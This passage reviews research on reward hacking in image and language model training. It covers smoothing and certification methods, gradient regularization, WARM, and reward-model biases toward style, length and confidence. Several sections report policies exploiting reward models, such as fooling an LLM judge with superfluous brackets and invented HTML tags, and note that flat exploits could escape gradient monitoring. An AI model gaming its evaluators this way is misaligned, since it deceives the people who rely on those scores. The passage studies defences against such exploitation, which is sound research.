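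To test whether steepness accompanies reward hacking, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on the reward model HPSv2. During training they measured sharpness, defined as the average drop in score after the one-step change. They also tracked scores from PickScore and ImageReward, two reward models not used in training, as proxies for human preference. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

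These correlations fit the narrow-peak hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The measurements come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during a run will be negatively correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Kim and Sim also note that the single step correlated better with held-out preference than multi-step versions did. If the correlation depended on the true minimum over the neighborhood, a more accurate estimate of that minimum should have correlated at least as well.

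#### Results by method and backbone

The full method, RSA-FT, perturbs both the generated image and the parameters of the generator, which is the policy here. It generates the image with parameters moved slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then changes the image by the step above. The reward model stays fixed. Training then updates the generator's original parameters using the gradient at the perturbed point.

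Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing training methods, which differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through and how they skip the rest. The table gives the ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each perturbation alone and with both. The original generator scored −0.069.

| Training method | No perturbation | Image only | Parameters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
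| DRaFT | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

The paper's main results give 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune with both perturbations. The 1.452 is probably an error, because the text agrees with the different DRTune value in the table above. PickScore also rose with both perturbations, although DRTune's rose only from 21.91 to 21.92. Either perturbation alone lowered DRTune's PickScore to 21.83.

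RSA-FT also helped on larger generators. On the same test prompts, it raised DRTune's ImageReward score from 1.095 to 1.208 on SDXL, from 1.162 to 1.212 on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.926 to 0.961 on Flux.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3 showed slight reward hacking, since plain DRTune raised the HPSv2 score but lowered PickScore from 22.40 before training to 22.33. With RSA-FT, PickScore was 22.41.

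AlignProp is the most striking case. Without RSA-FT, it raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 23.6 to 24.9 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, which looks like reward hacking. With RSA-FT, PickScore rose to 21.53, but HPSv2 also rose, to 32.0. If RSA-FT only removed exploits, one would expect a lower proxy reward and a higher held-out score. Plain AlignProp had barely improved the proxy, whereas ReFL reached 35.0 without any flattening, so RSA-FT may have helped AlignProp mostly by making a poorly functioning optimizer work. RSA-FT also raised the proxy for the other three methods. Comparing generators at equal HPSv2 scores would help separate better optimization from protection against hacking, but the published tables compare only the final models.

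A policy can also hack less because it has moved less from its starting point. This may partly explain the result for ReFL. Kim and Sim measured the distance between the trained and original generators' images using FID, a standard metric for comparing sets of images. With RSA-FT, this distance fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

The perturbation is tiny. The best value of ρ was 0.01, and a 512 by 512 pixel color image contains 786,432 numbers. If ρ limits the length of the change to the whole image, as the formula implies, each number changes by about 0.00001. At that scale RSA-FT is close to a pure penalty on steepness. It therefore resembles the method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which acts on the policy's update and whose proof uses a Gaussian-smoothed reward.

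Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they regard as supporting evidence but too small for firm conclusions. RSA-FT has no certificate, because a single downhill step may miss the true minimum. Kim and Sim chose the single step for efficiency and did not test Gaussian averaging, which they say might improve robustness.

### Averaging a reward predictor over Gaussian noise

*Flat-Consensus Diffusion for Robust Data Reshaping under Noisy Evaluator* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did use Gaussian averaging, but for a very different task. Its system, FCDiff, searches for useful transformations of the columns of a data table, such as taking the logarithm of income or multiplying age by body mass index. The real reward is the accuracy of a model trained on the transformed table. This reward is slow to compute, and the search can't follow its gradient, so FCDiff encodes each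 sequence of transformations as a point in a continuous space and trains a network to predict the reward there.

A diffusion model then generates new points, guided by the gradient of the predicted reward. Instead of using the gradient at one point z, FCDiff adds Gaussian noise to z several times and follows the gradient of

(1/K) · Σ R(z + noise_k)

where R is the reward predictor and K the number of noisy copies. This is the smoothed reward from the theory of certificates, estimated from a few draws. FCDiff also runs the search many times and averages the endpoints, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards.

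Cao and colleagues tested FCDiff on eight datasets. They corrupted the rewards during the search with random noise that included occasional large outliers, then measured the final result without noise. FCDiff had a higher average score than ordinary guided diffusion on all eight. The differences were small. On the four regression datasets, the score rose by 0.001 to 0.004, for example from 0.687 to 0.691. FCDiff's average score was about level with that of an evolutionary search, but its worst results were better.

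These comparisons combine smoothing with endpoint averaging. For smoothing alone, Cao and colleagues report results measured by the reward predictor, which is the proxy. Smoothing raised the average of the lowest tenth of predicted rewards from 1.10 to 2.17 on one classification dataset and from 0.50 to 0.81 on another. It also made the predicted reward less sensitive to small changes in the solutions. On a further dataset, they moved each solution slightly in the direction that changed its predicted reward most, and the predicted reward varied by 40% under ordinary guidance and by 2.4% with smoothing.

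This supports part of the geometric argument, since a search guided by a smoothed reward ended up in flatter regions. But solutions in flatter regions of the proxy need not be much better in reality. On the dataset where the real score rose from 0.687 to 0.691, a separate experiment found that the average solution's predicted reward rose from 21.5 under ordinary guidance to 1,411 with smoothing and 1,507 with the full method. The two experiments may have started the search differently, so the figures don't describe the same runs. Still, a seventyfold increase in the proxy alongside a gain of 0.004 in the real score gives little sign that smoothing restrained the optimizer. As with AlignProp, smoothing seems to have made the proxy easier to increase.

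One possible reason is that averaging reduces the gradient's variance. Cao and colleagues report that going from one noisy copy to four reduced it by several orders of magnitude, and that adding more copies helped little. Averaging four independent draws should reduce the variance only fourfold, so something else in their setup must have contributed. A less variable gradient helps when the reward is noisy, but it also helps a policy move toward any error that smoothing has not removed.

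FCDiff addresses random noise in the evaluator, but a reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same response. Cao and colleagues tested this difference by weakening the reward predictor in three ways. Smoothing still helped when they removed half of the training labels or added noise to them. It was not enough when they used a network too small to learn the task, because the predictor was systematically wrong and averaging did not remove its errors. They conclude that smoothing reduces variance but not bias. Like Kim and Sim, they report no certificates.

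### Reward models trained on noisy images

A reward model can also be trained on noisy inputs. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an image reward model, DiNa-LRM, from a pretrained diffusion model, which can already process noisy images. During training, they added Gaussian noise to the compressed representation of each image and gave the model the noise level as an input. Training across the whole range of noise levels gave an average accuracy of 70.7% on four sets of human comparisons, against 64.9% for training on clean images. Adjusting the training loss to treat preferences as less certain at higher noise levels raised this to 71.5%. The model scored images most accurately at intermediate noise levels.

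Liu and colleagues then trained an image generator on this reward for 150 steps, computing the reward on inputs that were 60% image and 40% noise. The held-out PickScore rose along with the proxy, and rose faster than when the generator was trained on HPSv3, a larger reward model that scores clean images. This shows that a generator can learn from a reward computed on noisy inputs, but not that the noise prevented hacking, because the two reward models also differ in architecture and image representation. In longer runs the generator still overoptimized, for example by inserting irrelevant objects. The version used for training scored images at one noise level and did not average over many draws. Another version combines three noise levels, but it merges the features inside the network before scoring, so the theorems about averaged scores do not apply directly.

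### The missing experiment with language

For language reward models, the closest experiments use paraphrases instead of Gaussian noise. *reWordBench* (2025) trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The model became more robust to paraphrasing and to other kinds of changes it had not seen in training, and using it for alignment produced better outputs. This gives some support to the view that some exploitable errors depend on wording, but the method changes how the reward model is trained rather than averaging its scores.

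*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that watch a robot and judge its progress on a written instruction. Averaging a model's scores over several paraphrases of the instruction reduced the inconsistencies but did not eliminate them. Training the model to give consistent scores substantially improved both robustness and accuracy, without having to score every paraphrase at each use. The paraphrases varied only the instruction, not the robot's behavior, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when averaging covers variations of the output that a policy controls.

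As of December 2026, no published study appears to have averaged a language reward model over noise in its input, trained a policy on the result and reported certificates. Ono and colleagues come closest, certifying against changes to the reward model's parameters. Tools for certifying scores on text exist. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives certificates for any bounded function of a text under random changes to its tokens, which would include a reward mapped to a fixed range.

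Researchers could test whether smoothing removes exploitable errors before training a new policy. They could take responses from a policy that had already overoptimized an ordinary reward model and compare their base and smoothed scores with a gold model's scores. As a control, they would need responses that received equally high base scores without exploiting the reward model's errors. If the exploiting responses sit on narrow peaks in the reward, smoothing should lower their scores much more than the control scores. If both fall by the same amount, smoothing has only compressed the scale.

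A full experiment would then train policies on the raw reward, a bounded reward, and a reward that is both bounded and smoothed. Comparing the policies' gold scores at equal KL divergence would show whether smoothing improves on bounding alone, and whether it does more than slow the policy down. Comparing them at equal proxy reward would be misleading because smoothing changes the proxy's scale. The certificates should cover responses from both early and late in training, since a reward model that is stable on ordinary text may be much less stable on the responses that optimization selects.

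## The view that smoothing should act on the reward model's parameters or the policy's update

Many of a reward model's errors have little to do with exact wording, but adding noise to a response only shows how the model treats similar responses. The model learned its parameters from a limited set of comparisons, and a different set would have produced somewhat different parameters. On this view, smoothing should perturb the parameters because they are uncertain. A related proposal leaves the reward model unchanged and modifies the policy's update to steer training away from regions where the reward rises steeply.

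### Changing the text or changing the reward model

Perturbing the parameters shows whether a slightly different reward model would give the same response a similar score, whereas perturbing the input shows whether a slightly different response would get a similar score from the same model.

Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, although length does not affect quality. A 600-word answer then outscores an equally good 200-word answer by 2 points. Deleting five words from the longer answer lowers its score by only 0.025, so averaging over small edits leaves the error in place. Now suppose that reward models trained on other samples of comparisons would add different amounts per 100 words, normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 0.4. About one in ten of them would score the shorter answer higher. That disagreement suggests that the data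 only weakly support the preference for length.

Conversely, an odd string of symbols might get a high score from every nearby reward model but lose it when one symbol changes. Only perturbing the input would expose this error. Neither kind of perturbation exposes a broad error that all nearby reward models share.

For language, smoothing over parameters is more practical than smoothing over text because parameters are continuous, so Gaussian noise makes sense. The developer has to choose a distance between reward models instead of a distance between texts.

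### The sign-preservation radius

Ono and colleagues based a training method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), on this idea. For each response, the method computes how far the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage, which would reverse the direction of the training step. Doing this for all parameters requires a separate gradient for every response, which proved too computationally demanding for larger reward models. SignCert-PO therefore considers changes only to the weights w of the final linear layer (the head) and holds the last-layer features h fixed.

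Let h̄ be the average feature vector of all the responses sampled for a prompt. The advantage of response j is then

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

The head's constant term cancels because it adds the same amount to every score. If w changes by δ, the advantage changes by δ · (h_j − h̄). A change of a given length has the largest effect when it points along h_j − h̄, and it then moves the advantage by ‖δ‖ · ‖h_j − h̄‖. No change shorter than

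Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

can flip the sign. Δ_j is the sign-preservation radius. The denominator, the feature deviation, measures how far the response's features lie from the group's average.

The same radius follows from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight in w. The advantage is now normally distributed around A_j with standard deviation σ‖h_j − h̄‖, so it keeps its sign with probability

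p = Φ( |A_j| / (σ‖h_j − h̄‖) )

Substituting this into the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) gives |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖. The noise level cancels, and nobody needs to draw any samples.

Like noise in the last-layer features, the noise here cancels when averaged, so the smoothed advantage equals the base advantage. Ono and colleagues note similarly, in Bayesian terms, that averaging each advantage over a Gaussian distribution of heads centered on the trained one results in ordinary training. SignCert-PO uses the radius from randomized smoothing but omits the averaging.

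### From a radius to a training weight

To use the radius in training, SignCert-PO imagines an adversary who may change the head by up to ε. For each response, the adversary picks the change that most weakens the advantage. A positive advantage falls by ε‖h_j − h̄‖ and a negative one rises by the same amount. In both cases the result is the original advantage multiplied by

1 − ε/Δ_j

Suppose ε = 0.6. One response has an advantage of 2 and a feature deviation of 4, so its radius is 0.5 and its weight is −0.2. Another has an advantage of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.5, so its radius is 1 and its weight is 0.4. Multiplying each advantage by its weight gives new advantages of −0.4 and 0.2. Training therefore makes the higher-scoring response less likely, because its features are so unusual that a small change to the head could flip the sign of its original advantage.

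Ono and colleagues describe this as down-weighting, but they let the weight fall below zero, which reverses the sign of the advantage and trains the policy against the reward model's doubtful verdicts. The effect is large for close calls. A response with an advantage of 0.01 and a deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of −29, which turns its advantage into −0.29. With the same deviation, an advantage of −0.01 would become +0.29.

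How often this happens depends on ε, which the method resets for each batch to a chosen quantile of the responses' radii. At a quantile of 0.4, 40% of responses have a radius below ε, and training pushes each of them in the opposite direction to what the reward model indicates.

The adversary chooses separately for each response, so there may be no single reward model that produces all these worst cases at once. A shared adversary would be more realistic, but attacking the plain sum of a group's advantages achieves nothing, because that sum is zero whatever the head. Attacking the policy's average reward produces a single penalty on the average feature vector, which doesn't separate reliable responses from unreliable ones. Ono and colleagues also describe a shared adversary that attacks the positive and negative advantages as two separate sums. It would be less pessimistic, but it requires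 solving a joint optimization problem for each group.

### Results against a gold model

The main experiments follow the gold-model design. In the best-documented case, the policy was a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters that learned to summarize Reddit posts. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 116,000 pairs of summaries, and a reward model the same size as the policy learned from those labels. The table gives the share of summaries that beat a human-written reference, according to the gold model and to Gemma-3-27B, which was not used in training.

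| Method | Gold model | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified training | 21.0% | 13.3% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 25.1% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 43.7% |

The ensemble method, from Coste and colleagues, subtracts a penalty when the reward models disagree. One summary from a policy trained this way degenerated into repetitions of "help". BSPO keeps the policy close to responses that the initial policy might have produced. AdvPO, from *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, is the closest earlier method to SignCert-PO. It estimates a single reward model's uncertainty from its last-layer features, but it needs the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO needs only the reward model's head and the policy's responses, and it adds almost no computing time.

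The 39-point gap between SignCert-PO and unmodified training comes mostly from a late collapse in the unmodified policy, which peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%, so a developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain about 6 points from it. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current responses achieved nearly as much, at 57.6%, and combining the two methods gave 62.3%.

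The advantage also shrinks or disappears when the reward model or the policy is stronger. With a policy of 6.9 billion parameters, SignCert-PO scored 89.0% and unmodified training 87.3%, in one run each. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same summarization task, SignCert-PO scored 66.0% and unmodified training 66.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Raising the quantile for this model from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%, even though the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%. A policy can therefore stay among responses that its reward model judges more accurately and still learn less. When a Pythia reward model overfitted after 20 passes over the preference data, unmodified training scored 64% and SignCert-PO 56% at its best setting.

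Ono and colleagues used SignCert-PO together with a KL penalty in these experiments. For Pythia 1B, the KL coefficient was 0.01 both with SignCert-PO and in unmodified training.

Another problem is that each method's settings were chosen for the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. This makes the comparison between methods fairly even, but all the scores are somewhat optimistic, and a developer without a gold model could not choose settings this way. The choice matters a great deal. For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO scored 20.3% at a quantile of 0.1, which is no better than unmodified training, and 60.0% at 0.4.

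#### Which responses the method distrusts

A response can have a small radius because its advantage is small or because its features are unusual. Reward hacking should mostly involve unusual features, since a response that exploits the reward model gets a high score. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among eight actions. Two of the actions score highest on the proxy but poorly on the true reward, and by design their features differ sharply from those of the other six. Ordinary training converges on these two actions, while SignCert-PO avoids them.

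Hong, Lee and colleagues provide some independent support for this mechanism in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, which identifies excessive spread in the lengths of reward models' feature vectors as the main source of overoptimization.

In the language experiments, however, small advantages mattered more. When Ono and colleagues sorted responses by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly from the lowest weights to the highest, while the feature deviation stayed comparatively flat. They then replaced the radius with one that depends only on the advantage. This version scored 54.3%, so 33 of the 39 points gained over unmodified training did not require the feature deviation. Most of the improvement apparently came from how the method treats responses with small advantages, a different mechanism from the one in the toy problem.

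### What the word "certified" covers

The certified radius is exact for changes to the head, with all other parameters held fixed. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia reward model, the head has 2,048 weights.

For changes to all parameters, Ono and colleagues derive an approximate radius by treating the reward model as linear near its current parameters:

|A_j| / ‖∇A_j‖

Here ∇A_j is the gradient of the advantage with respect to every parameter. Its squared length is the squared feature deviation plus a nonnegative term from the earlier layers, which is how the paper proves that the head radius is at least as large as this approximate radius. For example, if a response has an advantage of 2, a feature deviation of 4, and an earlier-layer gradient of length 30, the head radius is 0.5 but the radius for all parameters is about 0.07. The certificate can thus greatly overstate how robust the sign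 is to changes elsewhere in the network. Even the smaller figure is only an estimate, because the network isn't linear.

The head radius may still rank responses usefully. To test this, Ono and colleagues added noise to all the parameters of the Pythia reward model, and separately to its input embeddings, and recorded how often each response's advantage kept its sign. Advantages kept their sign more often for responses with larger radii, with rank correlations of 0.72 for parameter noise and 0.67 for embedding noise. Those responses' advantages also agreed more often with the gold model. This is encouraging, and one of the few direct links between input and parameter perturbations in a language reward model. But a large advantage should keep its sign under almost any moderate perturbation, so the correlations may reflect the size of the advantage more than the geometry of the features.

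The radius also lacks a natural unit. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing the head by ten would leave every score unchanged but cut every radius tenfold. Setting ε at a quantile avoids this problem because only the relative sizes of the radii then affect training. However, the threshold is then no longer a fixed standard of reliability, since at a quantile of 0.4, 40% of responses fall below it however good the reward model is.

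A better-motivated distance would take the reward model's training comparisons into account. If they determine some directions of the head precisely and barely constrain others, a change of the same size is less plausible in the precisely determined directions. Ono and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian approximation yields the same kind of radius, with the feature deviation rescaled to reflect this difference. Computing this radius requires the training comparisons, which developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have.

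Under either distance, the certificate compares the reward model with its neighbors. If the head rewards length and so does every other head within the radius, the certified sign is wrong.

### Averaging separately trained reward models

Random noise around one head averages out, but separately trained reward models can differ in ways that do not cancel completely. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) use such differences in *WARM*. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their parameters into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

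Averaging the parameters of neural networks normally produces a useless network. It works here because the reward models share the same pretraining, and the networks on the straight line between such fine-tuned models also perform well, a property called linear mode connectivity. If the reward models differed only in their heads, the averaged model's score would exactly equal the average of their scores. When the whole networks differ, its score approximates that average, and the approximation improves as their parameters get closer together.

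The average keeps what the reward models have in common and dilutes what only one of them learned. If five reward models had independent errors of equal variance on some response, averaging their scores would cut that variance to a fifth. In a summarization experiment, Ramé and colleagues found that a policy trained on the averaged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, but the method comes with no certificate. In the follow-up *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) average the policies trained on reward models instead of the reward models themselves.

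### Penalizing steepness in the policy's update

Another option is to change the policy's update, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes. The paper argues that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp maximum, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. It therefore proposes maximizing the average reward J minus a penalty on the squared length of J's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

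The gradient of that penalty would be costly to compute exactly, so the method estimates it in two steps. It first computes the ordinary policy gradient g. It then moves the parameters a small distance t·g and computes the gradient again, which gives g′. Finally, it returns to the original parameters and updates them in the direction

g − γ(g′ − g)/t

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope gets steeper ahead, the correction shortens the step. If the slope levels off, the correction lengthens it. In one experiment on mathematics problems, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

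#### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument treats a response as a point in a continuous space. For each prompt, the policy picks a mean point and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size. Averaging the reward over this noise gives the reward model's Gaussian-smoothed score at the mean, so the policy's own randomness does the smoothing.

A small change in the policy's parameters shifts the mean slightly. If the average reward barely falls under any such shift, the smoothed reward must be nearly flat around the mean. If the slope of the proxy reward also changes by at most B per unit of distance, the unsmoothed reward at the mean can be steeper than the smoothed reward by at most B times the average length of the noise. When the unsmoothed reward is not steep, the policy will rarely produce two similar responses with very different scores.

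The last step concerns the true reward, which the argument assumes to be Lipschitz with constant L. Two responses no more than d apart then differ in true quality by at most Ld. If the reward model separates them by more than some larger amount K, it is wrong about that pair. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair, and let S(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model's average loss must then exceed that of the true reward by at least

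2 · (S(K) − S(Ld))² · P

For Ld = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 0.1, this is about 0.022.

Because the inequality is a lower bound, it shows that sharp pairs imply errors but not that their absence implies accuracy. When P is zero, the bound guarantees only that the extra loss is not negative, so flatness removes one source of error without removing the others.

The assumption about slopes is also more restrictive than it looks. For a Gaussian peak of height 10 and width 0.1 in ten dimensions, the slope near the top changes at a rate of 1,000 per unit of distance. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, its average length is about 0.62. The theorem then allows the unsmoothed reward a slope of about 617, even if the smoothed reward is perfectly flat. The peak is never steeper than 61, so the theorem cannot exclude it, although it is the kind of error the theorem is meant to exclude.

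Language models produce discrete tokens rather than Gaussian points, and the argument holds only if responses that are close under the chosen distance are also similar in quality. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest measuring distance in the model's hidden features. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

#### Reference resets

The first experiments use an existing technique called reference resets. Every few hundred steps, the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty always measures divergence from a recent version of the policy.

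On the Reddit summarization task, resets raised the gold win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, it fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. Within each cycle, the gradient's length spiked and then declined. The sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses declined with it.

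One might suspect that resets merely weaken the KL penalty. In theory they do. If each cycle runs to its optimum, the policy after k cycles is proportional to

π₁ · exp(k · r/β)

where π₁ is the original policy. A single run with a penalty of β/k has the same optimum. But when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two for Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were similar and the gold reward was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering β during training helped, though not as much as resets did.

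The policy's path therefore matters, not only the theoretical endpoint. Flatness is one explanation. The paper also suggests that the gradual schedule did worse because each new reference keeps the policy near a good region it has already found. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributes.

#### Experiments with the explicit penalty

The explicit penalty can replace the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons used to train the reward models and judged the final responses against reference answers. The win rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5 were as follows.

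| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performed best at every model size, but its lead was less than 2 points at the two smaller ones. When the whole process was repeated for the 1.5B model, with new starting policies and reward models, gradient regularization's win rate ranged from 28% to 40%, and it beat the KL penalty all three times. Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization in the run with the most accurate reward model, where there was presumably less hacking to prevent.

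The effect was largest when another language model served as the grader. The policies solved grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which saw the correct answer, rated each solution from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the policies learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B policy went from solving 37.5% of the test problems before training to 1.9% afterward. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with gradient regularization 67.8%. A 0.5B policy, averaged over three runs, solved 20.7% without regularization, 24.2% with the KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularization.

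Some of this gain may come from better optimization in general. When a program checked the answers, so that there was no judge to fool, gradient regularization still raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy from 72.9% to 75.7%. But that improvement is too small to explain the difference between 1.9% and 67.8%. The method clearly prevented hacking in this experiment, although the 1.5B result comes from a single run.

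It is less clear that it did so for the reason given in the theory. The gradient's length rose just as the unregularized 0.5B policy began to exploit the judge, which is consistent with a sharp maximum. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post about a simpler setting, also reports sharp maxima in policies that hack their reward. But two changes that would bring the method closer to the theory made it worse. In theory, the second gradient should use fresh responses from the shifted policy, but the method reuses the old ones. With Pythia 1B, using fresh responses lowered the best win rate from 58.4% to 53.0%. Shifting all the policy's parameters, instead of leaving out the first and last layers, lowered the best result to 53.6%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the first drop to noisier gradients and suspect that the second reflects instability. Each figure comes from one run, so the differences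 could also be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favor maxima that are flat but wrong. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any solution that contains a certain phrase. Once the policy always includes the phrase, its reward is high and small changes to the policy don't affect it. The penalty would then be close to zero, and a developer monitoring the gradient for signs of hacking would see nothing unusual. They did not encounter this problem and knew of no reward with such a maximum, though the plateaus described in *Reward Under Attack* may be examples.

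## The view that averaging leaves the important errors in place

Flat but wrong maxima are a problem for every kind of smoothing. On the sceptical view, the most important errors are broad ones that persist under small changes to an answer, such as a preference for long, confident or heavily formatted answers. Support for this view comes from short calculations about Gaussian noise and from evidence of biases in real reward models. None of the studies that found these biases smoothed a reward over noisy inputs, so the claim that smoothing would fail on them is an inference.

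### Scores that averaging cannot reorder

Suppose a score is linear in its input, r(x) = w · x + b. Adding noise z changes the score by w · z, which averages to zero. The smoothed score therefore equals the base score at every input and every noise level.

Suppose one feature records how confident an answer sounds, and each unit adds 2 points to the score. An answer that sounds 1.5 units more confident than an equally good one scores 3 points higher. Noise with σ = 0.2 on this feature moves a single noisy score by about 0.4 points, and noise with σ = 20 moves it by about 40. The average gap is 3 points in both cases. More noise only increases the number of draws the developer needs to measure it.

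A quadratic score, r(x) = xᵀMx + w · x + b, fares no better. Its average over the noise is

r(x) + σ² · (sum of the diagonal entries of M)

The extra term does not depend on x, so averaging shifts every input's score by the same amount. If the score follows a parabola in some feature, rising to a peak and then falling, the peak stays where it was. Averaging can change the order of two inputs only if the score's curvature varies from input to input.

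The shift is the same only for inputs with equally many coordinates, and in text, a longer response has more embeddings to add noise to. If every token contributed a quadratic term, averaging would shift the scores of long responses more than those of short ones, which could itself create a preference for or against length.

Certificates require a bounded score or a median, but these don't remove a linear preference either. The noisy scores of a response follow a normal distribution centered on its base score, so their median is the base score. If the developer applies a sigmoid to each noisy score and then averages the results, the average still increases with the base score, because the noise has the same spread for every response. Both methods therefore keep responses to the same prompt in their original order.

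All this is exact if the noise enters at the last-layer features, where the score is linear by construction. The certificate can then be actively misleading. Ono and colleagues derive the radius within which noise-sized changes to the features cannot flip the sign of a response's advantage, and find

|A_j| / ‖w‖

The denominator is the same for every response, so the response with the largest advantage gets the largest radius. If the highest-scoring response in a group is an exploit, it also gets the strongest certificate.

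Moving the noise to the final layer's weights does not help either, because averaging over those weights gives the ordinary policy update, as Ono and colleagues note.

Noise in the embeddings passes through the whole nonlinear network, so the exact result no longer applies. Averaging still does not change a bonus that depends only on the token count, whatever its shape, because Gaussian noise changes the embeddings but not how many there are. Every noisy copy of a 600-token answer has 600 tokens. Deleting a random tenth of the tokens would change the count, but it would shrink a linear length bonus by about a tenth for every response, leaving the order of the bonuses unchanged.

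### Errors wider than the noise

The formula for a Gaussian peak gives the same message for errors that are neither linear nor quadratic. Take an error of height 10 and width 1 in ten dimensions, and noise with σ = 0.2. Averaging lowers its height to

10 · (1 / 1.04)⁵ ≈ 8.2

whereas a peak of the same height and width 0.1 falls to 0.003.

A developer could add more noise, but this would also shrink the real improvement. If that improvement is again a hill of height 3 and width 2, the noise level has to reach about 0.63 before the hill stands higher than the error, and by then the hill has dropped from 3 to 1.9. Smoothing separates errors from real quality only if they differ in width. If the error were as wide as the hill, averaging would shrink both by the same factor, and the error would stay higher at every noise level.

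A modest reduction in an error can still matter to the policy. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, up to a common factor. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that an error's effect on the policy grows exponentially with its size divided by β. With β = 1, an error of 10 points gives a response about 22,000 times the weight it should have. Lowering the error to 8.2 reduces this sixfold, but the response still gets about 3,700 times the weight it should have, which is far too much.

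### Length, formatting and confidence

The evidence that real reward models have such wide errors is strong for style. RM-Bench pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt, with each written in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. Its Hard split contains the pairs in which the worse response has the more elaborate style (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). A reward model that judges content should do about as well on those pairs as on the others.

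*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the Hard split. On its chat prompts, seven of the eight scored the better response higher in less than a third of pairs, and the lowest figure was 16.5%. Guessing would have given 50%, so style regularly outweighs content in these models.

Reward models can err in either direction on length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, using a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model barely distinguished the concise correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove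 the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

The models were more consistent on confidence, and all five scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. On questions that a model otherwise judged correctly, it also favored a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

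Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias by finding a single direction in the last-layer features, such as the average difference between long and concise answers, and deleting that component before scoring. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and reward on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Much of the length bias therefore behaves like a linear preference, which averaging over noise in the features leaves unchanged. The method did not work for the preference for agreeing with users, because it also removed agreement with users who were right.

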